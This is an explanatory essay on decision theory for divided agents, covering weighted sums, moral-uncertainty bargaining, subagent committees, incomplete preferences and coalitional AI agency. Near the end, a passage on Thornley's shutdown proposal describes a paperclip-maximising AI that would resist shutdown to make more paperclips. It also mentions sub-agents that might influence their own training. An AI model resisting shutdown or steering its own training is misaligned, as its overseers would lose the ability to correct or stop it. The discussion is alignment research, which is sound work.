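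The weights are also hard to interpret. As Mononen notes in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, critics have long objected that nobody can separate them from the scale of the utilities. Doubling the loyal part's utilities and halving its weight leaves every choice the same. Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, explains that a weight combines two decisions: how large a share each party should have, and how to convert its utilities into common units. For a society, one might set the shares by imagining that one is equally likely to be any of its members. A person torn between moral theories might instead set them by how likely they think each theory is to be true.

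### Following the likeliest theory or averaging them all

Suppose a diner is choosing between meat and a salad. They have a 60% credence, or degree of belief, that eating meat is fine, in which case they would slightly prefer it, and a 40% credence that it is as bad as cannibalism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) discuss this case in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* and compare several rules for making such choices.

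The most popular rule treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about the weather. Each theory gives each option a score for how choiceworthy it is, and the person picks the option with the highest expected score. With some made-up scores, the diner's choice looks like this:

| Choice | If meat is fine (60%) | If meat is like cannibalism (40%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
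| Meat | 1 | −100 | −39.4 |
| Salad | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The diner orders the salad, although they think meat is probably fine. This is Harsanyi's weighted sum with credences as the shares.

A simpler rule is to follow whichever theory one finds most likely. This makes that theory the controlling part, and the diner eats the meat. The rule needs no common scale, but it ignores how much is at stake. It also depends on how the person counts theories. If the diner divides the permissive theory into two versions with a credence of 30% each, the strict theory becomes the most likely at 40%. The diner must then order the salad, although they are no more worried about eating meat than before.

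Averaging the theories avoids both problems, but it needs a common scale. Neither theory implies that eating meat, if wrong, is a hundred times as important as the diner's taste for it. Averaging also lets a theory that the person hardly believes outweigh all the others if the stakes are high enough under that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a woman named Heiyau who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. However, about 10 billion billion insects are alive at any time, over a billion times the number of humans. With so many insects, even her tiny credence that they can suffer leads her to devote almost all her time and money to helping them.

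In one sense Heiyau's ranking takes all her beliefs into account. But it is almost the same ranking she would have if she were certain that insects suffer, which she thinks is almost certainly false. So a weighted sum can give nearly the same result as putting one part in charge, even when the person has very little confidence in that part.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt aren't sure that this is a mistake. Ordinary expected utility theory also requires people to accept a tiny chance of a huge enough benefit. They cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any theory that avoids this result is too timid, because it sometimes rules out trading a minute drop in the chance of success for an arbitrarily large increase in the prize.

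Averaging also may not give the diner a fixed goal. Suppose they read a convincing defence of eating meat, and their credence in the strict theory falls below 1%. Given the scores in the table, they now order the meat. One could say that their goal hasn't changed, because they have always wanted to do what is most choiceworthy and have only changed their mind about what that is. They would then be like the walker who leaves the umbrella at home after a better forecast. This description suits Arpaly's Diana, who cares about doing whatever is right, but not Deirdre, who cares directly about other people's welfare and freedom. If someone like Deirdre comes to care less about animals, her ranking of outcomes has changed.

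### Letting the theories bargain

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider treating the theories as parties to a negotiation. People sometimes picture this as an inner parliament, where each theory has seats in proportion to the person's credence in it. To predict the outcome, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people. With two theories, the person chooses the option that maximises

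(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where *u* is an option's score according to each theory, *p* is the person's credence in the theory, and *d* is its score for the "disagreement point", meaning what happens if the negotiation fails.

Suppose the person with the brother is torn between a loyal theory and an impartial one, and each theory's disagreement point is its worst outcome, with a score of 0. The last column gives the weighted sum for comparison:

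| Option | Loyal score | Impartial score | Product, 50% credence in loyalty | Product, 80% credence | Weighted sum, 80% credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the brother | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Most to the brother | 8 | 3 | 4.90 | 6.57 | 7 |
| Split | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| All to strangers | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With a credence of 80% in loyalty, the weighted sum ranks giving everything to the brother highest, while the bargain leaves something for strangers. The bargain also doesn't depend on a common scale. Doubling all the loyal scores multiplies every product in a column by the same number, so the same option still wins. With the equal-weight sum, that doubling changed the winner from the split to giving everything to the brother. Dividing a theory into two identical copies doesn't change the bargain's result either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original one.

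One weakness is that the result depends on the disagreement point, the outcome if the parties fail to agree. People who negotiate usually have one, but moral theories don't really negotiate, so there is no fact about what theirs would be. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates, including each theory's worst outcome, doing nothing, and a lottery that picks a theory at random in proportion to credence, but none is clearly right.

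The bargain can also come out the same no matter how bad eating meat is under the strict theory. If the diner considers this meal in isolation, and each theory's disagreement point is its worst outcome, the solution is always a lottery with a 60% chance of meat and a 40% chance of salad.

The stakes start to matter when a compromise between the theories can cover several choices. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give a million dollars either to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally divided between a utilitarian theory, on which the choice of donation matters far more, and a common-sense theory, on which the choice about killing matters far more.

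| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny bargains over these two choices separately, she tosses a coin for each, and each theory scores 0 on average. If she bargains over them together, she follows each theory on the choice that matters more under it, and both score 9. Bargaining therefore works best when a person settles all their choices at once, which nobody can do. By contrast, someone who maximises a weighted sum can usually take separate choices one at a time, because the values of the choices add up.

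Many people like bargaining because it supports compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who is unsure whether poverty or animal welfare is the better cause and wants to give some money to each. If each extra dollar given to a cause does as much good as the last, maximizing the weighted sum means giving everything to one cause unless the two are exactly tied. Bargaining lets him divide the money, but staking it all on a suitably weighted coin toss counts as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people like James would accept the toss as a substitute. They tentatively conclude that at least one version of averaging is better than bargaining. They think the best reason to disagree is that bargaining makes it harder for unlikely theories to dominate decisions, though it doesn't always prevent this.

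### When the parts disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's third condition was that all the parts assign the same probabilities to events. Suppose a person has a free Saturday, which the loyal part wants to spend with the brother and the impartial part wants to spend volunteering. Whatever the weather, each part scores the day 1 if it gets its way and 0 if it doesn't. The loyal part thinks the chance of rain is 90%, while the impartial part thinks it is 10%.

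A fair coin toss would give each part an expected score of 0.5. The person could instead visit the brother if it rains and volunteer if it doesn't. Each part then expects to get its way with a probability of 0.9, so both prefer this plan to the toss.

A person with fixed weights has no reason to follow the plan. Once Saturday comes, the weather makes no difference to the weighted sum, so the person visits the brother if loyalty has the larger weight and volunteers if impartiality does. They could follow the plan only if the weights were exactly equal, by using the weather to break the tie.

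In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) use a slightly richer example to rule out tie-breaking. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each scores a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects a score of 27, more than the 20 from sharing it equally.

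No fixed weights can match this. If Alice's weight is below a third, Bob gets the whole cake whatever its colour. Between a third and two thirds, they share it, and above two thirds Alice gets it all. At exactly a third, the robot could choose between sharing the cake and giving it all to Bob, but Alice would still never expect more than 20. The same is true of Bob at two thirds.

The robot therefore has to change the weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves that a policy is efficient, meaning that no party can do better without another doing worse, only if it follows two rules. It must judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs, and it must multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that the party gave to what the robot has seen so far. If the loyal and impartial parts start with equal weights, one rainy Saturday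 changes the ratio between them to 9:1, and a second, with the same predictions, would change it to 81:1.

The proof treats the arrangement as a single decision problem, as if a hidden coin toss at the start determined which part is right about both the facts and the values. Rain is then evidence that the loyal part was right about the weather, and because the same toss determined the values, it is also evidence that family should come first. An agent who believed in the coin toss would behave exactly as the theorem requires.

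Being right about the weather doesn't make the loyal part right about morality, and Critch calls this link a fiction. But he suggests that a person who roughly followed such a policy might feel they were "finding an answer" to a moral question as the weights changed.

The policy is fixed, but it doesn't give the person a fixed goal, because they rank the brother above volunteering after a wet morning and below it after a dry one. Describing the outcomes more finely, as "the brother in the rain" and so on, is no better than the redescription that gave a special value to "the brother on Monday", because neither part cares about the weather.

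Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane had reached a related and more pessimistic conclusion in 1989. They considered two people who maximise expected utility and differ in both their probabilities and their values. If a compromise must respect every preference the two share and also maximise expected utility, it has to copy one person's preferences. In a divided person, that would mean putting one part in charge of both beliefs and values. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991) extends the analysis to prizes whose value depends on circumstances, and shows that a compromise is still possible only under very restrictive conditions. Critch's policy avoids this result because its agent has no single forecast of the weather. The agent uses the loyal part's forecast to judge what is good for the loyal part, and the impartial part's forecast to judge what is good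 for the impartial part.

Another response is that the person should ignore some of the preferences their parts share. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, explain that such agreement can be "spurious", because differences in belief and differences in value happen to cancel out. In the Saturday plan, for example, each part expects to get its way with a probability of 0.9, but there is only one Saturday, and at least one part is badly wrong about the rain. They describe how Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler address this by applying the Pareto condition only to choices where everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. The whole then maximises a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, using a weighted average of their beliefs. If the loyal and impartial parts have equal weights, the person thinks the chance of rain is 50% and the plan is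 no better than a coin toss.

The repair also has problems. Pivato and Tchouante imagine that Ann and Bob both start by giving three possibilities probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. Ann secretly learns that the third is false, and Bob secretly learns that the first is false. Each is now 96% sure that the second is false, so they agree to bet against it. But if they shared what they know, they would see that the second must be true and that they are certain to lose.

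People can avoid this mistake by sharing what they know, which should usually be easier for the parts of one person than for Ann and Bob. More shared evidence also tends to bring opinions closer together, according to *Two perspectives on consensus for (Bayesian) inference and decisions*. Harsanyi's condition of shared probabilities is therefore more plausible within one person than across a society. It can still fail, as it did for the employee who believed at work that her career would make her happiest and at home that her family would.

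The case for shifting weights is also weaker within one person. Critch was thinking of countries that might build a powerful AI system together. If the terms aren't attractive enough, each country can build its own, so it makes sense to offer them a bet that both want. A person's loyal and impartial parts can't separate, whatever the terms, and the person has to live with both after the bet is over.

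### Is it fairer to toss a coin?

Even when the parts agree on the facts, a weighted sum can seem unfair. Suppose the person has a car to give away instead of money. The loyal part scores giving it to the brother at 10 and giving it to a charity for strangers at 0, and the impartial part does the reverse. With equal weights, either gift has a value of 5, and so does tossing a coin to decide. The person is therefore indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the car to the brother. If the weights are even slightly unequal, the person prefers one of the gifts to the toss.

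Many people would say the coin toss is better because it gives both parts a chance. A defender of the weighted sum can answer that one part will still end up with nothing, and that neither part wanted a chance for its own sake. If either had, its utilities should already have included that.

Garrabrant prefers to maximise a product, as in Nash's solution. With equal shares, the product is 0 if the car goes to either the brother or the charity. The toss gives each part an expected 5, so its product is 5.

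He argues that the product combines what is attractive about two other rules, maximising the sum and making the worst-off party as well off as possible. Each of these rules is vulnerable to what philosophers call a utility monster. If Cookie Monster gets an enormous amount of utility from every cookie, the first rule gives him nearly everything. If Oscar the Grouch hates everything and gets only a tiny amount of utility even from the best world, the second rule devotes nearly everything to cheering him up.

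Both problems depend on the units for each party's utility. Garrabrant proves that there is always a choice of units for which the two rules agree, and that they then pick the option with the highest product. In the money example, this means dividing every score by 6. The split then scores 1 for each part, while either extreme scores 1.67 for one part and 0 for the other, so the split has the highest total and is best for the worse-off part.

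The result of the product rule still depends on how one divides the person into parts. *Respecting your local preferences* describes a wish to play video games that competes with another aim in five situations. The other aim has one unit at stake in the first situation, two in the second, and so on up to five, and it holds two thirds of the power. If each situation has its own part that wants to play, and these parts share the remaining third equally, the product is highest when the person always plays in the first situation, half the time in the second, a third of the time in the third, and so on. If a single part holds that third and cares only about the total amount of play, the product is highest when the person always plays in the first two situations and never in the others.

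The rule also violates the independence axiom. Under the rule, giving the car to the brother is as good as giving it to the charity, since both have a product of 0. By independence, replacing one with the other in a lottery should never make the lottery worse. But if the brother replaces the charity in the coin toss, he gets the car for certain, and the product falls from 5 to 0. A person who follows the rule therefore has no utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

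Giving up independence can lead to bad sequences of choices. Suppose the person can also sell the car cheaply and divide the money, which scores 4 for each part. Before the toss, the product rule favours tossing, because each part expects 5. After the toss, one part is due to get 10 and the other 0, which makes the product 0, so the rule favours selling. The person therefore sells the car whichever way the coin lands, and each part gets 4. If the person had been sure to follow the result of the toss, each part would have had an expected score of 5.

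In *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, Gustafsson (2021) makes a similar objection to a broader family of views, which give extra weight to whoever has the worst expectations. He argues that these views can prescribe a series of choices that leaves everyone with worse expectations.

The person can avoid this by sticking to the result of the toss, on the grounds that the losing part had a fair chance. They would then give the car to the brother after heads and to the charity after tails, although the options are the same either way and neither part cares about the coin. This may be fair to both parts, but it doesn't follow a fixed ranking of outcomes.

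## Two people who must agree on a pizza: do sub-agents merge into one agent?

Weighted sums, bargains and coin tosses are all ways to decide what a divided person should do when their parts disagree. The parts could instead leave things as they are until they all accept a change. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth argued that such a group can behave sensibly without a utility function, though he changed his mind four years later.

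### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Wentworth imagines a committee of two that orders pizza. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. They swap their current pizza for another only if neither loses by it. They will therefore swap plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for a pizza with both. But they won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni.

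No utility function over toppings captures this. If either topping had a higher utility, the committee would give up the other to get it. If their utilities were equal, the committee would be indifferent between them, so it would trade pepperoni for a slightly larger mushroom pizza. But the pepperoni fan would refuse that trade. The committee's preferences are incomplete, meaning they leave some pairs of options unranked. The doctor was in the same position when duty, family and ambition could each veto her choice of job.

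One can still number the pizzas so that the committee only moves to a higher number, for example 0 for plain cheese, 1 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 3 for both. Wentworth calls this a weak utility function. Swapping the numbers for pepperoni and mushroom would work just as well, because the committee has no hidden favourite between those two and prefers to keep whichever it already has.

Nobody can use a money pump on this committee. Each swap it accepts leaves both members at least as well off as before, so no series of swaps can leave either of them worse off than at the start. The recruiter could charge the doctor $60 for a round trip because her parts decided by majority. If each part had had a veto, the recruiter couldn't have sold her the first swap.

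The committee's final choice depends on what it was offered first. Wentworth gives another example, a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. He represents the traveller by splitting "New York" into two states, one for each route. Similarly, a financial market generally has no utility function even if every trader has one, because different histories leave different traders rich.

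Splitting states this way resembles the trick of treating "the brother on Monday" and "the brother on Tuesday" as different outcomes. It seems fair for markets, since traders care who owns what. But Wentworth also allows hidden states that nobody has identified, and with enough of them a committee could fit almost any record of choices.

### Are people like committees?

According to Wentworth, a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. Each member ranks the options, and the committee prefers one option to another exactly when every member ranks it higher. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences. Complete preferences need one member, and the pizza committee needs two. It would need three if a third topping had its own fan.

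The order dimension doesn't measure how many parts a person really has. With three vetoes, the doctor has no preference between any two of her jobs, but two members could produce the same result if one ranked the jobs A, B, C and the other C, B, A.

Wentworth conjectures that people's choices are usually close to those of a committee of utility maximisers. If an AI could calculate someone's preferences from a complete map of their brain, he would expect it to find several optimisers negotiating rather than one. His main evidence is that human behaviour depends heavily on what has happened before, but we would also see this if people simply formed habits.

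One reader of the essay objected that a committee in which everyone must agree sounds like a unified mind. In people with akrasia, groups of parts seem to struggle against each other. For example, Huck's conscience objected to his lie about Jim but couldn't stop him. Another reader suggested counting only the parts that are strong enough to block a particular decision. That would fit Huck, but it makes the conjecture hard to test, because we can decide afterwards which parts were strong enough.

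A committee with vetoes also can't have circular preferences. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports experimental data in which incomplete and intransitive preferences appear together, and adds that economists have no standard model of choice under uncertainty that allows both.

Gambles complicate this further, and Wentworth left them as an open problem. In the car example, the loyal part wanted to give the car to the brother and the impartial part wanted to give it to a charity. Selling it cheaply scored 4 for each part, and a coin toss between the two gifts gave each an expected 5. A committee of the two parts would prefer the toss to the sale, but it wouldn't prefer either gift to the sale, because one part would object each time. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes an axiom that rules out preferring a gamble to a guaranteed outcome without preferring any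 of the gamble's possible results to that outcome. It proves that this axiom conflicts with independence when an agent has incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of outcomes.

### John and David sign a contract

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell reject the conclusion of the earlier essay. They credit the argument to another AI researcher, Nate Soares, who had persuaded Wentworth that the members of a committee would make a deal and end up acting as one utility maximiser. They illustrate it with their own tastes in pizza:

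| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David share a pizza and sometimes get the chance to swap it for another, which they do only if both prefer the new one. Both like pepperoni better than mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Each could agree to give up his veto if the other does the same.

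Suppose they share a pizza on four evenings. On the first, they have mushroom, and the only other option is anchovy. On each of the other three, they have anchovy, and the only other option is pepperoni.

| Agreement | Pizzas eaten | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1 mushroom, 3 anchovy | 10 | 5 |
| Both give them up | 1 anchovy, 3 pepperoni | 9 | 10 |
| John gives his up, David has a 1 in 3 chance of having to | On average, 3 anchovy, 1 pepperoni | 11 | 6 |

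A simple exchange of vetoes is bad for David, because he loses anchovy three times and gains it only once. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw when the contract is signed. If David has a one in three chance of having to give up his veto, they can expect to eat anchovy as often as before, and to get one pepperoni pizza instead of the mushroom one. Both are better off on average. Unlike a weighted sum, this doesn't require anyone to compare David's units of utility with John's, because the contract replaces a pizza with one they both prefer.

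If David loses the draw, the two have a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If he wins, the only pair they still can't rank is anchovy and pepperoni. Those two can be given the same utility, since Wentworth and Lorell allow a utility maximiser to refuse swaps between options with equal utility.

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if there are three options, such as mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, where the agent prefers the second to the first but has no preference between the third and either of them. They argue that some contract can then always make the second option more likely and the first less likely without changing the chance of the third. If no such three options exist, the options fall into groups, with no preferences inside a group and a clear ranking of the groups. Numbering the groups in order gives a utility function. So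 the only preferences that a contract can't improve are those of a utility maximiser.

### What the contract requires

Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive sketch and describe ways it could fail. John and David must be able to bind themselves to the contract, because once David is holding an anchovy pizza, he would rather break the contract than give the pizza up. They must also agree about which offers to expect. If David thinks they will often have the chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni and John thinks they rarely will, there may be no terms that both find attractive. In that case they could bet on their disagreement, as Critch and Russell's Alice and Bob did over the colour of their cake.

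It is also odd that the two men consider all their future pizzas when they sign the contract but only the next one when they make a swap. Wentworth and Lorell say this makes sense if a far-sighted designer, or evolution, produces a short-sighted agent. If John and David also looked ahead when swapping, they might accept a mushroom pizza they don't much want because they expect to meet a vegetarian who will trade a sausage pizza for it. The value of each topping would then depend on the offers they still expected, so they would have a shared policy but no fixed ranking of toppings, and the contract would have to change with their expectations.

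Finally, they have to agree on terms. In the example, both gain from any contract in which John gives up his veto and David has a chance between 1/6 and 2/3 of having to give up his. David prefers a chance near 1/6, and John prefers one near 2/3. The argument shows that both can gain, but it doesn't determine how they should divide the gain, just as Harsanyi's theorem didn't determine the weights.

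### Does anything force an agent to complete its preferences?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that agents must have complete preferences. Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) gives an example. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint choc chip, yet prefer mint choc chip to mint. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that several leading decision theorists, including Robert Aumann, have argued that rationality doesn't require completeness.

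People in AI safety often say that theorems show an agent must either maximise expected utility or follow plans that are bad by its own standards. Thornley argued in 2023 that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took completeness as an axiom. The other theorems people cite either assume it too or are about an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

The remaining issue is the money pump. Suppose you have mint choc chip, and someone offers to swap it for pistachio and then to swap the pistachio for plain mint. Since you have no preference in either case, you might accept both offers and end up with plain mint, which you like less than the mint choc chip you started with. But unlike Gustafsson's academic, who had circular preferences and liked each new contract better than the last, you could have refused either swap without going against any preference.

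Thornley's solution is never to choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. Once you have given up the mint choc chip, you refuse the plain mint and keep the pistachio. You never have to act against a preference to follow this rule, as long as your preferences are transitive, you know which offers are coming and you plan ahead.

A committee that keeps what it has would avoid this pump too, because it would never give up the mint choc chip. But it does badly if the offers come in a different order. Suppose it has plain mint and can swap it for pistachio, then the pistachio for mint choc chip. It keeps the plain mint, although it could have had something better. John and David have the same problem with mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni. Someone who follows Thornley's approach looks ahead, sees that keeping the plain mint is worse than another available plan, and accepts the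 pistachio. They can then keep it or swap it for mint choc chip. Thornley concludes that Wentworth and Lorell have found a fault in short-sighted vetoes, not in incomplete preferences.

Wentworth objected that agents rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley replied that agents can treat a swap as a gamble on what will follow. Suppose you are an accountant torn between accounting and music. If you became a musician, you would have a small chance of later moving to an accounting job that pays a dollar more than your current one. It would be odd to say that this chance obliges you to take up music. You may have no preference between your job and the gamble, in which case keeping the job isn't a mistake.

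Gustafsson (2022) defends completeness with money pumps, and argues that it is irrational for your preferences between options to depend on what happened in the past. On this view, if you are holding a pistachio ice cream, it shouldn't matter that you turned down mint choc chip a minute ago. Thornley answers that someone designing an AI needs to know only whether it can stick to a plan, not whether doing so is rational. A person deciding how to live can't ignore the question of rationality so easily. But Thornley's rule is less demanding for them than it would be for the academic, because they would use the past only to choose between options they can't rank, while he would have to turn down a contract he preferred.

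Thornley's rule protects the agent as a whole, but not each of its parts. Suppose John and David have mushroom and know they can swap it for anchovy and then for pepperoni. The rule lets them accept the anchovy and stop there, because as a pair they don't rank anchovy below either mushroom or pepperoni. John would then get 1 instead of the 2 he started with. The rule works for one person who can't rank two flavours, but before giving up the mushroom, John would want David to promise to make the second swap.

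### Do the gaps close over time?

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) formalizes this kind of rule as Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent rules out any available plan that is worse than another, along with any it considers exactly as good as one it has ruled out. Of the remaining plans, it avoids those that were worse than one it could have followed earlier, and it may choose any of the others. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about the future, provided it plans by working backwards from its later choices.

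However, an agent that keeps refusing whatever is worse than something it once turned down might gradually come to act as if it could rank everything. Petersen calls this trammelling. He argues that it doesn't happen if the agent knew from the start which choices it might face. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water five metres away in another direction. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up. But it could just as well have set off for the water, so we haven't learned that it prefers hay.

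The result is different when an option comes as a surprise. Suppose you give up mint choc chip for pistachio and only then learn that you can swap the pistachio for plain mint. Under the rule, you will always refuse, just as if you preferred pistachio to plain mint. Petersen proves a limit on this effect for options that fall into separate classes, where two options are comparable exactly when they are in the same class. However many surprises there are, the agent's choice stays open among at least as many options as there are classes.

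This limit doesn't apply to most people, because their options don't fall into such classes. Thornley says he would choose pistachio over mint with raisins, although he can't rank pistachio against plain mint. Mint with raisins is therefore comparable with both pistachio and plain mint, which violates Petersen's condition. The same is true of John and David, who both rank sausage above mushroom and anchovy. Their gaps might persist through a long series of surprises, but this proof doesn't guarantee it.

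Wentworth also rejected Petersen's account of the mule. In his view, an agent that chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it has completed its preferences all at once instead of gradually. If we want to know what the agent will do, it doesn't matter that it could have picked another plan.

Petersen replied that one choice doesn't settle what the agent will do next time. Suppose someone picks pistachio from a choice of plain mint, mint choc chip and pistachio. Given the same choice again, they might take the mint choc chip. We can't represent them as indifferent between the two, because then they would always choose pistachio with nuts, which they like better than plain pistachio, if it were added to the options. They might still choose the mint choc chip.

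Petersen seems to be right about the person's preferences, and Wentworth about any single run of choices, since some utility function will fit nearly any one run. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also shows that insisting on a complete ranking can make a fully rational person look only partly rational. This happens when she has two utility functions in mind and an observer makes her choose between options she can't compare.

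### An AI with gaps it never meets

Thornley's interest in incomplete preferences comes from the problem of designing an AI that won't resist shutdown. He had earlier proved that, under certain assumptions, many agents would have reason to prevent their own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out these assumptions, which include transitive preferences. Thornley now proposes to train AIs that have preferences only between "lives" of the same length.

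For example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips can either let people shut it down or resist. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and has a 10% chance of lasting long enough to make two more. If it resists, it doesn't make the first paperclip, but its chance of lasting rises to 90%. Its expected total is 1.2 paperclips if it allows shutdown and 1.8 if it resists, so an ordinary paperclip maximiser would resist. Thornley's AI compares the options separately for each length of life. If its life is short, it makes one paperclip by allowing shutdown and none by resisting. If its life is long, it makes three by allowing shutdown and two by resisting. It allows shutdown because that produces more paperclips in both cases.

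Thornley reports that the training method has worked well in simple agents. He also points out that these AIs would have complete preferences in practice. Every real choice leaves some chance of each length of life, and the AI can rank all options of that kind. It maximises expected utility as if it couldn't affect how long it will last. Its preferences have gaps only between options it will never have to choose between, whereas the accountant who might become a musician does have to choose between options they can't rank.

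Even if nothing forces an agent to complete its preferences, it may have no reason to keep them incomplete. Thornley has acknowledged this weakness in his proposal. Someone who prefers pistachio to mint has a reason to resist having that preference reversed, because they would then choose the flavour they now like less. But if they have no preference between the two, acquiring one wouldn't lead them to choose a flavour they now consider worse.

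### When could the parts of one person make such a contract?

Suppose the doctor has taken the job at the clinic near her home, and only family and ambition care how she spends her evenings. Sometimes she stays late at the clinic, sometimes she leaves on time and works for a quiet hour after the children are asleep, and sometimes she answers emails at the dinner table. Ambition ranks staying late first, the quiet hour second and emails at dinner last. Family ranks the quiet hour first, emails at dinner second and staying late last. These rankings match David's and John's rankings of anchovy, pepperoni and mushroom.

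On some days colleagues need answers by eight, so she must either stay late or answer emails at dinner. The family sub-agent vetoes staying late, so she answers them at dinner. On other days she is already set to stay late, and the ambition sub-agent vetoes leaving. If each sub-agent gives way once, she stays late as often as before and has a quiet hour instead of one spoiled dinner.

This works only if both parts are present together and each can block a decision. That seems possible for the doctor, who feels pulled both ways at once. It is harder for the employee, whose work self and family self take turns, and harder still for Schelling's smoker, whose two selves are never present together.

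Nobody can enforce the contract from outside, so it has to work like the smoker's personal rule. The ambition sub-agent gives way tonight because it expects the family sub-agent to give way next week, and refusing would end that cooperation. This requires a long series of similar evenings, so it wouldn't work for a single decision such as the employee's promotion.

The random draw is another weak point. Two times out of three, ambition keeps its veto and family gets nothing for giving up its own, so family would be tempted to reopen the matter, as the losing part was after the coin toss over the car. But over many evenings, the doctor doesn't need a draw. If ambition gives way on every third late night, both parts do as well as they would on average under the random contract.

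But this arrangement doesn't complete her preferences. She leaves the clinic on time some nights and stays late on others, although neither part cares which nights those are. A ranking that treated staying late and the quiet hour as equally good would fit her behavior until the quiet hour became slightly more pleasant. An indifferent person would then leave on time every night, but the doctor would still do so only every third night. Her parts can therefore get the contract's benefits without merging into an agent with a fixed goal.

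If the two parts made the random contract and ambition lost the draw, she would rank the quiet hour first, staying late second, and emails at dinner last. Neither part started with that ranking, but both accepted the procedure that produced it, so it is more plausibly her own than a ranking that a controlling part imposed.

The agreement need not last, though. Family accepted those terms when the doctor faced three late nights for every dinner with emails. If she expected only one late night per dinner, family would still lose 1 each time she stayed late instead of answering emails at dinner. In return, it would have only a one-in-three chance of gaining 2 from ambition giving way, which is worth less than 1. Family would then have good reason to reject the same terms if the two parts negotiated again.

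## A language model that plays several characters: agents built from agents

The part of the doctor that cares about her family and the part that is ambitious could bargain over her evenings without merging into one agent with a fixed goal. AI researchers disagree about whether the goals inside an advanced AI system would merge or keep bargaining. A related question already arises for language models, programs trained to predict the next piece of text. They learn from the writing of many people, and the same model can write as a patient tutor in one conversation and as a film villain in the next.

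### One fixed goal or a coalition

Many arguments about the dangers of AI assume that an advanced system will direct all its skills toward one unchanging goal. In a 2022 post, *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubted this assumption. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people in all areas.) One reason for doubt is that people have many skills and can still reconsider their deepest aims.

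In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests treating an agent's goals as sub-agents that bargain. He imagines a medieval believer who wants above all to get to heaven but later realises that neither souls nor heaven exist. If the goal were completely fixed, the believer would have to keep acting on convoluted hypotheticals in which God did exist. It makes more sense to drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive.

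Ngo therefore expects agents to face pressure both to protect their existing goals and to fit those goals into a simpler system. He treats the pressure to simplify as another party to the bargaining. An agent with a single goal is then a limiting case, in which this pressure has unlimited bargaining power.

Ngo calls the idea speculative and points out three problems. The sub-agents would need to understand their situation well enough to protect themselves, which is implausible for simple ones. Their bargains would also make no difference unless the AI could influence its own training, for example by choosing the data. And no one outside the agent enforces the bargains, so a later and wiser version might break promises that an earlier one made. Ngo tentatively answers that, as with the smoker's personal rule, an agent that breaks its past self's commitments can hardly expect its future self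 to keep the ones it makes now.

Kaj Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019) describes a theory of how human sub-agents might produce coherent behaviour without any one of them being in charge. In this theory, different brain systems send competing bids to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and the strongest bid suppresses the others. For example, if a predator bursts into a restaurant, a diner's bid to run away soon shuts down the bid to keep eating. Bids that have worked out well in the past grow stronger, so the person can behave sensibly even if no part of them ranks all the outcomes.

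### Should the parts merge?

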